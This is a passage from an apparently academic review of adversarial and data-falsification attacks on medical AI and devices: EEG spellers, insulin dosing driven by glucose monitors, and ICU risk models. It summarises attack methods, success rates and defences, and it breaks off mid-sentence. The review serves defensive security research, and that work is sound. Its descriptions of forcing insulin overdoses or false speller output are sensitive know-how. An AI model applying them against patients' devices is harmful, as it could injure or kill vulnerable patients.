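With white-box access and a budget of 0.2, the perturbation reduced three networks to roughly chance accuracy on all three tasks, whereas Zhang and Wu's module had pushed accuracy below chance. A fixed perturbation tends to drive every trial into the same class, so the classifier is right on that class and wrong on the rest, which gives 50% accuracy with two classes and 25% with four. For a user, this is just as bad as below-chance accuracy, because the interface gives the same output whatever they think. When the researchers chose the target class, 83% to 100% of trials ended up in it.

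Small adversarial patches covering only some electrodes and part of the trial still worked when placed at random positions, though less well as they shrank, so the attacker need not know exactly when a trial begins. Adding the same waveform to every electrode was much less effective, lowering EEGNet's accuracy on motor imagery from 61% to 37% but leaving another network at 74%. Giving each electrode its own waveform is easy in software but would be difficult with interference from outside the headset.

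Perturbations built on the neural networks had mixed effects on older, non-neural classifiers. On the error-related task, accuracy stayed at about 64%. On motor imagery, it fell from 58% to below 31%, but random noise with the same maximum amplitude lowered it to 27%, so the designed perturbations had no advantage at that amplitude. At smaller maximum amplitudes, they did more damage than noise.

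### Making a speller type another letter

A P300 speller shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns in turn. The user watches one character, and only the flashes of its row and column evoke a P300 response. The computer types the character where the row and column with the strongest responses cross. Single responses are weak, so the speller repeats the 12 flashes. The main experiment uses up to 15 repetitions, which take 31.5 seconds per character.

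In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked a P300 speller built on a method that won a public competition in 2015 and uses no neural network. They had white-box access and training recordings from the same user. For each training trial without a P300, they computed the gradient for making the trial look as if it had one. They scaled these gradients to equal length, added them up and filtered the sum to get a 350-millisecond template. The attacker adds this template to the EEG signal each time the row or column of the desired character flashes, and needs to know only the current trial's timing.

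On recordings of two people, the speller normally typed 91% and 93% of characters correctly. Under attack, it typed the user's character 4% to 5% of the time and the attacker's 95% and 91%. Averaged over the trial, the template was about a twentieth of the signal's size for one person and a thirtieth for the other. With five repetitions instead of 15, the attacker's success rates fell to 83% and 71%. Repetition makes the speller more reliable by cancelling random noise, but it also helps the attacker because the identical template adds up along with the true response.

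The results varied more among eight patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The attacker's character appeared in 74% to 100% of cases for four patients and 3% to 44% for the others. One patient's speller remained 98% correct. Each patient had only 14 test characters, so the individual figures are rough. Templates built on one patient had almost no effect on another, and a small timing error quickly weakened the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that hiding the flash times could serve as a defense.

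Another kind of speller makes all its characters flicker at once, each at its own frequency. The visual part of the brain oscillates at the frequency of the character the user is looking at, a response called the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). The classifier compares the EEG with sine waves at all 40 flicker frequencies, from 8 to 15.8 Hz, and picks the best match. The template hides a weak oscillation at the attacker's chosen frequency in the EEG. The researchers built the template from 40 of a user's trials and tested it on 200 others. It was about an eighteenth of the signal's size.

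The experiment covered the eight people, out of 35, for whom the speller worked best. Without an attack, it typed 80% to 90% of their characters correctly. Under attack, it typed the attacker's chosen character at least 91% of the time for five of them, and 75%, 58% and 17% of the time for the other three. Attack templates built for one person usually worked on others too, and they tolerated timing errors fairly well. A more elaborate classifier gave no protection. Templates built for the simple classifier forced the attacker's character 90% to 100% of the time on the elaborate one, even for the person with the 17% rate.

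Someone who only wants to disrupt an SSVEP speller may not need adversarial examples. A plain sine wave at one of the flicker frequencies, with similar energy to the templates, cut the speller's accuracy for one person from 80% to 48%.

A user would soon notice the wrong letters appearing. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a patient with no other way to communicate could not report the problem and might stop responding, which doctors could mistake for an inability to communicate.

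### Adversarial filters

Interfaces often apply a spatial filter during preprocessing, which replaces each electrode's signal with a weighted mix of all the electrodes at the same instant. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, turned such a filter into the attack. Their filter is a square table of weights W with one row and one column per electrode. It starts close to the table that leaves the signal unchanged, and the search then minimizes

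average of −L(θ, Wx, y) + α · (mean squared difference between Wx and x)

The first term raises the classifier's loss, and the second keeps the filtered trial close to the original. The researchers looked for the largest α at which accuracy still fell to chance, rather than setting a fixed distortion budget. This gives the least distortion that makes the classifier useless. The filter processes each time point separately, so it works without the trial's start time or later samples, but the attacker must control the preprocessing software.

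The table gives EEGNet's accuracy before and after three white-box attacks, with training and testing on the same person.

| Task | Perturbation computed for each trial | One universal perturbation | Adversarial filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 79% → 22% | 79% → 50% | 81% → 48% |
| Error-related negativity | 75% → 25% | 73% → 50% | 74% → 50% |
| Motor imagery | 67% → 16% | 61% → 25% | 66% → 25% |

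The attacks' strengths can't be compared across the columns, because the universal perturbation had two to four times the budget of the perturbation computed for each trial, and Meng and colleagues designed their filter to reduce accuracy to chance. Randomly chosen filters of the same kind barely affected EEGNet. Filters built for one network also reduced the accuracy of the other two to within about five percentage points of chance.

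The same idea works as a backdoor. Meng and colleagues passed 5% of the training trials through a random filter and labeled them all with the attacker's class. Networks trained on these data then put filtered trials from new people into that class 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 3% to 21% for networks trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary trials fell by less than four points. Success was lower when each network learned from a single person, at 41% and 46% for two networks on the error-related task, which the researchers attribute to the smaller training set, where 5% is only about 14 trials. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) describes a simpler trigger, a narrow repeating pulse that the attacker can add while the headset is recording.

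### Flicker that acts through the user's brain

An attacker can also change what the user sees, which requires access to the screen but not to the EEG signal or the classifier. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022), in *Adversarial Stimuli*, had seven people play the video game Pong with a 14-electrode consumer headset. The players imagined throwing a ball to move the paddle up and kicking one to move it down. In the attacked version, the paddle and ball flickered at 20 Hz at random intervals.

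The average score fell from 17.1 to 8, and all seven players did worse. The flicker also weakened the 8 to 12 Hz rhythm that motor imagery depends on, which could explain why the classifier performed poorly. However, a flickering ball may simply be harder to follow, and nobody played the flickering game with an ordinary controller for comparison. The researchers rejected divided attention as an explanation because an EEG measure of concentration rose, but this is indirect evidence from only seven players. The attack disrupted play but did not force any particular command.

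### Epilepsy diagnosis and sleep staging

Doctors use EEGs to diagnose epilepsy, and a diagnostic model can work on a stored recording, so the attacker does not have to act in real time. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked networks trained on CHB-MIT, a public set of epilepsy recordings. Some of the networks took raw EEG as input, and others took brain electrical activity maps (BEAMs), which show the strength of each brain rhythm across the scalp. Doctors use these maps to locate where seizures begin.

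To make a map, software splits each electrode's signal into four rhythms between 0.5 and 30 Hz, measures the power of each and interpolates between electrodes. The conversion used here is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot compute a gradient with respect to the EEG. Yu and colleagues instead applied FGSM to the map, read off the change at each electrode's position, altered the strength of the matching rhythm by that amount and converted the result back into an EEG.

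With white-box access, the attack's best success rate against networks that take maps as input was 59%, rising to 80% when the attack concentrated on a few electrodes and moments. The same altered recordings succeeded at most 1% of the time against networks that take raw EEG as input, but after a simple modification the attack reached 64% without distorting the signal more. These are the best results across four network designs, so the typical rate was lower. Yu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an attack made a seizure detection system with a simpler type of classifier label seizures as non-epileptic.

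Sleep staging is another medical use of EEG, in which software labels each 30-second window of a night's recording as waking or as a stage of sleep. None of the studies above attacked a sleep-staging model. In principle an attacker could edit the stored recording, as with epilepsy, but one wrong window among roughly a thousand matters little, so the attacker would have to alter many windows to change the overall result for the night.

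### Research interfaces and clinical systems

Nearly all these experiments concern research interfaces. Apart from the epilepsy study, the experiments closest to clinical practice used data from the eight speller patients and the P300 recordings, in which four of the eight participants were disabled. All the attacks used scalp signals, so none covered the implanted seizure stimulators that Wu and colleagues describe. Only the Pong experiment involved people using an interface live, and none of the attacks targeted a medical device in use.

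The studies are also not fully independent. Dongrui Wu of Huazhong University of Science and Technology co-authored the four on the jamming module, universal perturbations, spellers and filters. Three of these four test the same three networks on largely the same public recordings. Their agreement makes the results likely to hold for those networks and data, but it is weaker evidence about other systems.

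Bagley, Rose and colleagues (July 2026) review the security of neurotechnology in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*. They find that security research lags well behind the devices, the first of which are now passing clinical trials, and that much of the research has concerned EEG. They list machine-learning models as one point of attack and also cover ordinary threats such as ransomware and hardware tampering. Their examples include an attacker replacing a device's firmware during manufacture or a routine update. This could give the attacker the position in the signal path that Zhang and Wu's module requires, though none of the EEG experiments tested whether this is possible on a real device.

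## False glucose readings and insulin dosing

In automated insulin delivery (AID), a false glucose reading can lead to the wrong treatment without any human involvement. Falsifying a glucose reading is also simpler than falsifying an ECG or EEG, because the attacker only has to replace one number. The experiments differ mainly in how much of the path from sensor to patient they cover, and most stop at the glucose forecast or the insulin dose.

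### How a false reading becomes a dose

The continuous glucose monitor (CGM) sends each reading to software, which calculates an insulin dose from a forecast or fixed rules. The insulin lowers the patient's glucose over the following hours, and later readings show the result. The software also tracks "insulin on board", the insulin that the pump has delivered but the body has not yet used, so it does not treat the same high reading twice.

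When readings are accurate, this loop corrects dosing errors. If the pump delivers too much insulin, the next readings fall and the software cuts the dose. False readings break this correction because they don't follow the patient's glucose.

In a simplified example, a patient's target is 110 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. The true glucose is 90, but an attacker reports 160. The software orders (160 − 110) / 50 = 1 unit, which lowers the patient's glucose toward 40. Glucose below 70 is considered low (hypoglycemia), and below 54 it can cause seizures or a coma. After the body has used up that unit, the false reading is still 160, so the software orders another.

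A falsely high glucose reading makes the software deliver too much insulin, while a falsely low one makes it withhold insulin, so glucose climbs. *GlucOS* explains that too much insulin can be fatal within hours and too little within days, and that insulin can't be removed from the body once delivered. The patient can only eat sugar to counteract it. Most researchers therefore study attackers who report false highs.

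### Forcing a high forecast

Elnawawy and colleagues attacked the kind of glucose forecaster that a diabetes app uses to suggest insulin doses. The app they studied, DreaMed Advisor Pro, uses a confidential algorithm, so they used a public forecaster instead, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a series step by step and carries information forward. The data covered eight weeks for each of six people with type 1 diabetes in the public OhioT1DM collection. They tested a separate network for each patient and one trained on all six. Without an attack, the typical forecast error was about 18.3 mg/dL.

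The attacker intercepts the Bluetooth link and changes only the CGM values. The attacker can see the meals and insulin doses on the phone but does not know the network's parameters. A search tool tries substitute readings and ranks them by their effect on the forecast. Each substitute must lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 after a meal. The lower limits are the thresholds for high glucose in each state, and 499 is the highest reading in the data.

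The attack succeeded if it moved the forecast into the high range while the patient's glucose was normal or low. The table gives the success rates for the patients who were hardest and easiest to attack.

| True state | Meal state | Hardest patient | Easiest patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

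Fasting patients were easier to attack because a smaller change was enough to reach the high range. The researchers suspect that some patients' networks were more robust because those patients had richer histories.

The attacks had to raise a normal reading of 90 to at least 125 or 180, an increase of about two to five times the ordinary forecast error. A forecaster that simply repeated the latest reading would also have predicted high glucose from these inputs, so the success rates are little evidence of a weakness specific to neural networks. The failures are more surprising, because every substituted value was already high, yet more than half of the attacks on normal after-meal readings failed for the patient who was hardest to attack.

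Elnawawy and colleagues warn of a potentially fatal overdose, but they calculated no doses and simulated no patients. The link between a false forecast and an overdose is weakest when the patient is fasting. A false fasting forecast of 130 mg/dL counts as a successful attack, but it falls within the American Diabetes Association's target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, so it might lead to little or no extra insulin.

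### A real sensor and a rule-based controller

Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, extended the test from the sensor to the insulin dose, using a hardware-in-the-loop set-up in which real equipment runs against a simulated patient. A simulator calculated a virtual adult's glucose once a minute, and laboratory pumps mixed a sugar solution to match it. A real commercial CGM sat in the solution and sent its readings through a phone to OpenAPS, an open-source program that calculates insulin doses from fixed equations. The simulator then used the dose to calculate the patient's next glucose value.

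The virtual adult ate a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate. Over three runs without an attack, the continuous glucose monitor's readings differed from the true glucose by 3.6% on average. The average difference rose to 18.8% over three runs in which the researchers used software to replace the readings with higher ones during part of each run. OpenAPS recommended more insulin than it had without the attack, with a spike about 100 minutes into the run.

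CGMs typically shut down when readings are abnormal or change too fast, which can indicate a technical failure, but this one kept working despite the false data. Its true measurements reappeared whenever the attack briefly lapsed, so the sensing was intact. The average error of 18.8% would not have exposed the attack either, because it falls within the 10% to 20% that Bird and colleagues cite as typical accuracy limits for a CGM. That average includes periods without false readings, so the error during the attack must have been larger.

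The experiment covered one virtual adult and one meal, with no physical pump. Bird and colleagues warn that the extra insulin could become life-threatening if nobody notices, but they give no number for how far the virtual patient's glucose fell. They reported the attack to the CGM's manufacturer.

This attack caused a wrong dose without exploiting any learned model. OpenAPS worked as designed, but its input was false. That matters for the systems patients wear because, according to *GlucOS*, no AID system used a deep neural network in 2024, though some used simpler statistical methods. A more robust forecaster would not have helped, because its forecasts would still have relied on the false input.

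### Small changes to a dosing network

A neural network that sets insulin doses could add a weakness if small changes to its inputs changed the dose. In *ReLUSyn*, Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2020) tested a published artificial pancreas design for this weakness. The network takes 37 glucose values and 37 insulin values, recorded every five minutes over about three hours. Two more networks estimate the lowest and highest safe doses, and the system raises an alarm if the dose falls outside that range. The attacker therefore repeatedly aims for a dose just below the upper limit.

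The attacker has white-box access. Each neuron in the network computes max(0, w·x + b), where x is its input and w and b are fixed numbers. This function is flat below zero and a straight line above it. A solver can therefore represent the whole network exactly, using linear equations and an on-or-off choice for every neuron. In simplified form, it then searches for the smallest change Δx such that

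dose(x + Δx) lies in the chosen range, with every |Δxᵢ| ≤ 5

PGD can only fail to find an attack. A solver of this kind can also show that none exists within the limits.

In the main test, the correct output was 204 and the attacker wanted at least 210. Changing one input never achieved this. Changing two inputs worked for 13 of the 2,701 possible pairs, but only for outputs between 210 and 215. Changing all 74 inputs worked for every range tested, up to 220 to 221. In a broader test on 201 sets of inputs, the attacker could change one input by up to 20 and needed to raise the output by at least 10. This worked in 293 of 14,874 attempts, or about 2%.

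Kashyap and colleagues consider changing all 74 inputs impractical because the attacker would have to falsify 74 values every five minutes. But an attacker who controls the sensor link for three hours will have supplied all 37 glucose values, one at a time. Their paper does not report a test of this case, which is the most realistic one.

The largest increase was only about 8%, and the researchers did not simulate a patient to test their claim that many small overdoses could add up to a lethal one. The units are also doubtful. The paper gives ranges of 0 to 0.3 mg/dL for glucose and 100 to 300 for insulin, which would make more sense swapped, and it reports overdoses in mg/dL, a unit of glucose. The output of 204 may therefore be a predicted glucose level rather than a dose. The study shows that a solver can quickly find small, targeted changes to a network like this one, but it gives no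 reliable figure for the extra insulin.

### Changing the dose itself

An attacker who can control an insulin pump directly does not need to falsify glucose readings. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), a review, cites early experiments in which unencrypted radio links would have let an attacker deliver lethal insulin doses from at least 20 meters away. It also reports that the FDA warned about security weaknesses in these systems in 2019 and that security concerns have led to recalls of commercial products.

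Levy-Loboda, Sheetrit and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized insulin dose manipulation attack and its detection*, tailored this attack to the individual patient. The attacker predicts how the patient's glucose will respond to a given dose, then chooses an overdose or underdose accordingly. The researchers used 225,780 log entries from the pumps and CGMs of 47 people with type 1 diabetes, 34 of them children, and predicted glucose levels with nearly 90% accuracy. They used these predictions to simulate the attacks and the body's response, so no patient received a false dose.

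They then trained several models to recognize the attacks from patterns over time in the logs. The models were much better at detecting overdoses, which harm the patient faster, than underdoses. The gap was more than 25% in AUC, a measure of how well a detector separates attacks from normal records. Attacks on children were harder to detect than attacks on adults.

An attack that directly raises the insulin dose leaves the sensor working, so the patient's readings fall as the extra insulin takes effect. A CGM alarm can still go off, and the logs contain evidence of the attack. A falsely high reading hides the drop in glucose from both the patient and the software. This matters because the two best-tested safeguards for insulin delivery depend on accurate CGM readings.

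### Limits on an untrusted model or controller

*GlucOS* is designed to let patients use any dosing model, even a malicious one. It assumes that all correct algorithms deliver the same amount of insulin over a long enough period, because the patient's food determines the total. A good forecaster only delivers it earlier. *GlucOS* therefore runs a simple, reactive model alongside the untrusted one. The reactive model calculates insulin from the current reading and the insulin still active. The software lets the untrusted model get ahead of the reactive one by at most three hours' worth of the patient's background insulin. For a patient who normally needs one unit an hour between meals, that limit is three units.

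To test the limit, the researchers made a dosing model order ten times the correct amount of insulin for 21 virtual patients. Without the limit, the patients' time between 70 and 180 mg/dL fell from 88.44% to zero, and their glucose was always low. With the limit, they spent 78.22% of their time in range, above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends. Without the manipulation, the limit lowered average time in range slightly, from 88.44% to 86.84%.

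*GlucOS* excludes attacks on the CGM from its threat model, but includes an attacker who changes the patient's true glucose by serving food with a carefully chosen amount of carbohydrate. False readings would bypass the main limit on dosing because the reactive model uses the same sensor and would also call for too much insulin.

A separate check in *GlucOS* stops insulin when glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected. A falsely high reading makes glucose seem to fall too slowly, so the check might respond only after the attack ends and the reading drops back to its true value.

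Evidence from real patients is limited. Seven people used *GlucOS*, but only one used the full system to control a pump. The other six used only its early warnings of low glucose, and they spent less time with low glucose during the two-month study.

*KnowSafe* deals with a compromised controller, the software that decides the dose. Its safety program sits between the controller and the pump. One neural network forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes and another over the next two hours. If either forecast leaves the safe range, the program takes over, and a search algorithm plans a path back to the target within limits on how fast glucose can change. A third network converts the path into insulin doses. During training, the researchers penalized the networks for physiologically implausible forecasts and for doses that broke medical safety rules.

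In simulations of 20 patients, 6,545 attacks or faults would have pushed glucose out of range. *KnowSafe* prevented this in 92.8% of them, compared with 50.9% for a purely rule-based safeguard and 52.7% for neural networks trained without the medical rules. Glucose never fell below 54 mg/dL. The program intervened needlessly in 5.4% of the 11,095 harmless simulations, without causing new hazards.

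*KnowSafe* also assumes true sensor readings, but its developers tested it with false ones. They added a detector that sums the gaps between predicted and reported glucose and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. After an alarm, *KnowSafe* used values reconstructed from earlier, trusted readings. Its success rate fell only to 88.7%, but the share of simulations with low glucose rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. Every simulation covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise, conditions that make false readings easier to detect.

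### Recognizing false readings

Meals make false glucose readings hard to detect because they also cause rises that a model of the body may not predict. Emre Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, using a Kalman filter, which predicts the next reading from a model of the patient and corrects itself with each new one. A statistical test then checks whether the gap between prediction and reading is too large to be chance. A detector that tolerates the rise after a meal also lets an attacker add a false rise of similar size.

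The patient's history also affects detection. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on the glucose forecaster with 12 patients and added detectors that inspect the readings before the forecaster uses them. One detector flagged fewer false readings for a patient whose glucose was often outside the normal range, because false highs resembled that patient's usual readings.

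Their solution was to train the detectors on the patients who best resisted the attack. They scored the attack's effect on each patient at every point in time as

risk = S × (forecast without attack − forecast under attack)²

The weight S is 64 when low glucose appears high, 32 when normal glucose appears high, and 2 when normal glucose appears low. A forecast that moves from 90 to 210 therefore scores 32 × 120², or 460,800. The researchers grouped the patients by their scores over time and identified the three least vulnerable, who tended to have a higher proportion of normal readings.

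Training on these three patients instead of all 12 raised recall, the share of false readings caught, for two detectors. The gain was 27.5% for a method that compares each reading with its nearest neighbors and 16.8% for a method that learns a boundary around normal data. The nearest-neighbor method's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, fell by 5%. A third detector, based on a neural network, caught every false reading with either training set, so it needed only a quarter of the data.

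The threat model is narrow. The study tests one attack on one data collection, and the false readings are designed to fool the forecaster rather than the detectors. An attacker who knew about the detectors could choose smaller changes. The researchers also set the weights themselves, without specialists. In the system they describe, the patient has to approve each dose, but this adds a further check only if the patient has some reason to doubt the reading.

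### Faulty sensors without an attacker

In late 2025, a manufacturing fault caused some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors to report glucose levels that were too low. According to the FDA, a patient who trusted such a reading might eat too many carbohydrates or skip insulin. The fault came from one production line, which had made about 3 million sensors for the US market. Abbott received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide; 57 of the events and none of the deaths were in the United States. The American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* (2026) gives later figures of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths. These reports are associated with the fault but do not prove that it caused each injury or death.

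The error went in the opposite direction from the attacks in the experiments, and it lasted longer. Bird and colleagues describe high glucose that went undetected for days. This weakens the argument that patients would soon notice a false reading, at least when the reading is too low and the harm builds up slowly.

Like the attacks, an earlier fault could make glucose readings falsely high. epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) reports that the fault affected a small number of sensors, with two injuries and no deaths at that point. Far fewer sensors may have been involved, so the lower toll does not show that falsely high readings are safer. The FDA advised patients to check with a fingerstick blood test whenever their symptoms did not match the sensor. The same test would reveal tampering by an attacker who controls only the CGM's readings.

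## Attacks on models of vital signs and patient records

A glucose forecaster depends mostly on one measurement, so an attacker who controls the sensor controls most of the model's input. Models that predict death, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or general deterioration in hospital patients combine dozens of measurements from different sources. An attacker may control only a few of these, and the false values can be inconsistent with the rest. The attacks described here date from 2018 to 2026.

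### From a patient's chart to a table of numbers

Hospital measurements arrive at irregular times. A monitor tracks heart rate continuously, while a laboratory may measure creatinine, a waste product that shows how well the kidneys work, once a day. Many models need a regular table with one row per variable and one column per hour, so software has to fill the gaps. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) provides a standard procedure for this and aligned data on 35,239 intensive-care patients.

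How patient records are prepared for a model affects what an attacker can do. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, used six vital signs and 13 laboratory values over 48 hours, which gives 912 entries per patient. They filled each gap with the patient's own average for that variable. They also replaced values far outside the usual range with the previous value, so a false reading that extreme would never reach the model. They then rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1.

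Averaging can spread a false value, because if a patient had only one sodium test, its result fills the whole sodium row. Some models' inputs also record whether staff took a measurement, and Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used the pattern of missing values as a backdoor trigger in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*.

An attacker can spread tiny changes over thousands of ECG samples from one device. Doing the same to a patient's chart would require falsifying hundreds of entries from several devices and a laboratory. Attacks on charts therefore tend to make larger changes to fewer entries.

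### Changing a few entries in an intensive-care record

Sun and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes a patient's record hour by hour, to predict whether the patient would die in the hospital. They used 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, and 11% of these records were of patients who died. The network identified 81% of the deaths, but only 41% of its death predictions were correct.

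With white-box access, the attack looks for a table of changes Δ that minimizes

max(score of the current answer − score of the attacker's answer, 0) + λ · Σ|Δᵢⱼ|

The first part of the objective falls to zero once the network gives the answer the attacker wants. The second part is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, weighted by λ. At each step, the search resets any change smaller than λ to zero, so only entries with a strong effect on the answer stay altered.

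The researchers repeated the search with different values of λ and kept the result with the lowest score

D = √(M² + 2P²)

where M is the largest change and P is the share of entries changed. This score still favors fairly widespread changes. Altering one entry by 0.5 scores 0.5, while altering a tenth of all entries by 0.1 each scores only 0.17.

The attack made the network predict death for more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted would survive. It changed about 3% of the entries, or roughly 27 of 912, and none by more than 0.15. If heart rates in the data ranged from 40 to 140 beats a minute, a change of 0.15 would be 15 beats a minute.

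Making the network miss a high risk of death was harder than making it report a false one. This may be partly because the researchers trained it on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, which makes a model predict death more readily. Missing a high risk is also the more dangerous error, since a dying patient might get less attention. The network missed 19% of deaths even without an attack, and *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures in other mortality models. According to Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025), some of those models missed about 66% of injuries that could lead to death in the hospital.

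Sun and colleagues also ranked the measurements by how much the attack relied on them. To score each measurement, they multiplied the largest change in any patient at each hour by the share of patients whose entry changed at that hour, then added up the results for all 48 hours.

| Rank | Inventing a high risk | Hiding a high risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium (0.64) | Creatinine (1.95) |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide in arterial blood (0.61) | Sodium (1.48) |
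| 3 | Bicarbonate (0.57) | Lactate (0.72) |
| 4 | Glucose (0.51) | Bicarbonate (0.56) |
| 5 | Creatinine (0.46) | Blood acidity (0.54) |

All of these are laboratory values. The highest-ranked vital signs were heart rate, which came seventh for inventing a risk, and diastolic blood pressure, which came seventh for hiding one. An intruder on a poorly secured bedside monitor would therefore not control the entries that the attack used most. Vital signs could still be vulnerable, because the search was never limited to the monitor's signals.

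Most changes fell in the last few hours before the prediction, and their direction did not always make medical sense. For one sample patient, lowering creatinine helped produce a prediction of death, although a fall in creatinine usually means the kidneys are working better.

The researchers wanted to find measurements that staff should double-check because a small error could change the prediction, rather than to imitate an attacker. Their search therefore altered the finished table, including hourly values that the software had filled in. Changing one of these values without changing those for neighboring hours may not correspond to any false test result that an attacker could submit.

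### Keeping each variable's distribution and changing the correlations

Vital signs and laboratory values are correlated, and an attack can target those correlations. In *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025) developed such an attack for particle physics and also tested it on a model that predicts death in intensive care.

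The attacker first makes a histogram of each variable across all patients. To attack one patient's record, the attacker picks some variables at random and replaces each with a value drawn from its histogram. If the model's output changes, the attack stops. Otherwise the attacker draws new values, up to 100 times. The attacker needs a large set of patient data and the model's outputs, but not its parameters.

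If two patients have blood pressures of 180 over 100 and 90 over 60, swapping the second numbers gives 180 over 60 and 90 over 100. Each column still contains the same values, so checking one variable at a time would find nothing unusual. However, 90 over 100 is impossible, because the second number is the lowest pressure between heartbeats and cannot exceed the first.

The mortality model took 153 inputs from the public MIMIC-IV database, and the attack altered only the 33 that vary continuously. These were averages over 24 hours, so the model had no information about trends. Each variable's overall distribution stayed close to the original. When the attack redrew more variables, more predictions changed and the distributions matched the originals better. Flek and colleagues suggest that an attack on only a few variables needs more extreme values to change the prediction.

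An attack can preserve a distribution across thousands of patients and still make a large change to one patient's record. It could raise a heart rate from 70 to 130, and a patient whose heart rate is 130 might really be at higher risk. The altered record is then not an adversarial example in the strict sense, because its true label may have changed. The model's inputs also include systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, so a simple check that these three values are consistent would catch some of the altered records.

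The method may be more useful for training. When the researchers cut the training set to 9,198 patients and added altered records with the correct labels, the model's predictions improved modestly.

### A simulated system with ten vital signs

Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, attacked a simulated system that combines eight devices' readings of ten signs, including heart rate, blood pressure, glucose, blood oxygen and brain activity. Models sorted 17,000 sets of readings into 11 states, such as sleeping, exercise, high blood pressure and stroke.

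| Attack | Model | Accuracy before | Fall in accuracy (points) | Success in forcing a chosen state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Decision tree | 90.2% | 32.3 | 15.7% |
| HopSkipJump | Neural network | 85.1% | 24.1 | 20.4% |
| FGSM | Logistic regression | 88.1% | 3.0 | 0.3% |
| Zeroth-order optimization | Random forest | 90.2% | 12.3 | 8.2% |

Making the system err was much easier than forcing a particular wrong state. When the attacker could change readings only within a 10% threshold, HopSkipJump never achieved the chosen state. Newaz and colleagues class HopSkipJump as a white-box attack, but it uses only the model's decisions, so their strongest results may require less than white-box access. Compromising the glucose, heart rate and oxygen sensors helped the attacker most.

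A poisoning attack that altered 30% of the training data lowered accuracy by 27 to 28 points in three of the four models, but by only about 2 points in the random forest.

These figures are weak evidence about real patients. The readings came from separate public databases, including a synthetic ECG collection and a sleep database, so no single patient supplied all ten signs. The models could not learn how the signs normally change together in one person, and the attacker did not have to preserve those relationships.

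Synthetic data can also make a model look more robust than it is. *A Blockchain-Enabled Federated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Secure Wearable Biosensor-Based Health Monitoring* reports that FGSM attacks and missing vital signs barely changed its model's results. The paper cautions that simple clinical thresholds largely determined the labels in its synthetic data, so the result may not hold for real patients.

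### Early-warning and sepsis scores

No published study appears to have tested an attack on an early-warning or sepsis score that a hospital actually uses. Security researchers have paid little attention to risk prediction in general. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 109 papers on the security and privacy of healthcare AI. About 36% concerned diagnosis from images, and only about 2% concerned disease risk prediction.

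The closest experiments are in *ROAST*, which used research models. One model predicted sepsis from hourly records of more than 60,000 intensive-care patients, with up to 40 variables per hour. The attacker falsified only the heart rate and kept it within physiological limits, but could read the other variables and so choose a false heart rate that fitted the patient's blood pressure. This is the opposite of Flek and colleagues' approach, and a more realistic way to avoid notice. *ROAST* also altered the pacemaker rate to attack a model that predicts death.

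The sepsis data show why such an attack is hard to detect. On average, fewer than 5% of a patient's values were statistical outliers, but for one patient it was 37%. A detector that flags unusual values would raise many false alarms for a patient like that.

Many early-warning scores contain no learned model. The 2001 Modified Early Warning Score gives points for abnormal systolic blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) points out that such scores use fixed thresholds and ignore trends. An attacker would not need gradients or a surrogate model to manipulate them. If a score gave two points for 21 breaths a minute and none for 20, raising a reading of 20 by one breath would add two points. This would be false data injection. An attacker who controlled only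 the monitor could not change a nurse's assessment of consciousness.

### Diagnosis and drug codes

Other models predict disease from a patient's coded history, a sequence of visits that each add a set of standard codes for diagnoses or drugs. An attacker can replace, add or delete a code, but cannot change it slightly as they could a waveform.

In *MedAttacker*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) attacked models that predict heart failure, kidney disease or dementia from insurance claims. Patients averaged about 40 visits, with four or five diagnosis codes per visit. The attacker could not see the model's parameters but could submit altered histories and read the resulting risk scores.

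The attack first estimates how much each visit and each code contributes to the score. It uses these estimates to start a trial-and-error search for the codes to replace, and the search favors positions that worked in earlier attempts. For each position, it tries up to ten codes from the same medical category and keeps the one that moves the score furthest. In one example, three replacements lowered a heart failure score from 0.70 to 0.33. One of them replaced a code for lower back pain with a code for a neck condition.

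With at most five replacements in 20 visits, the success rates were:

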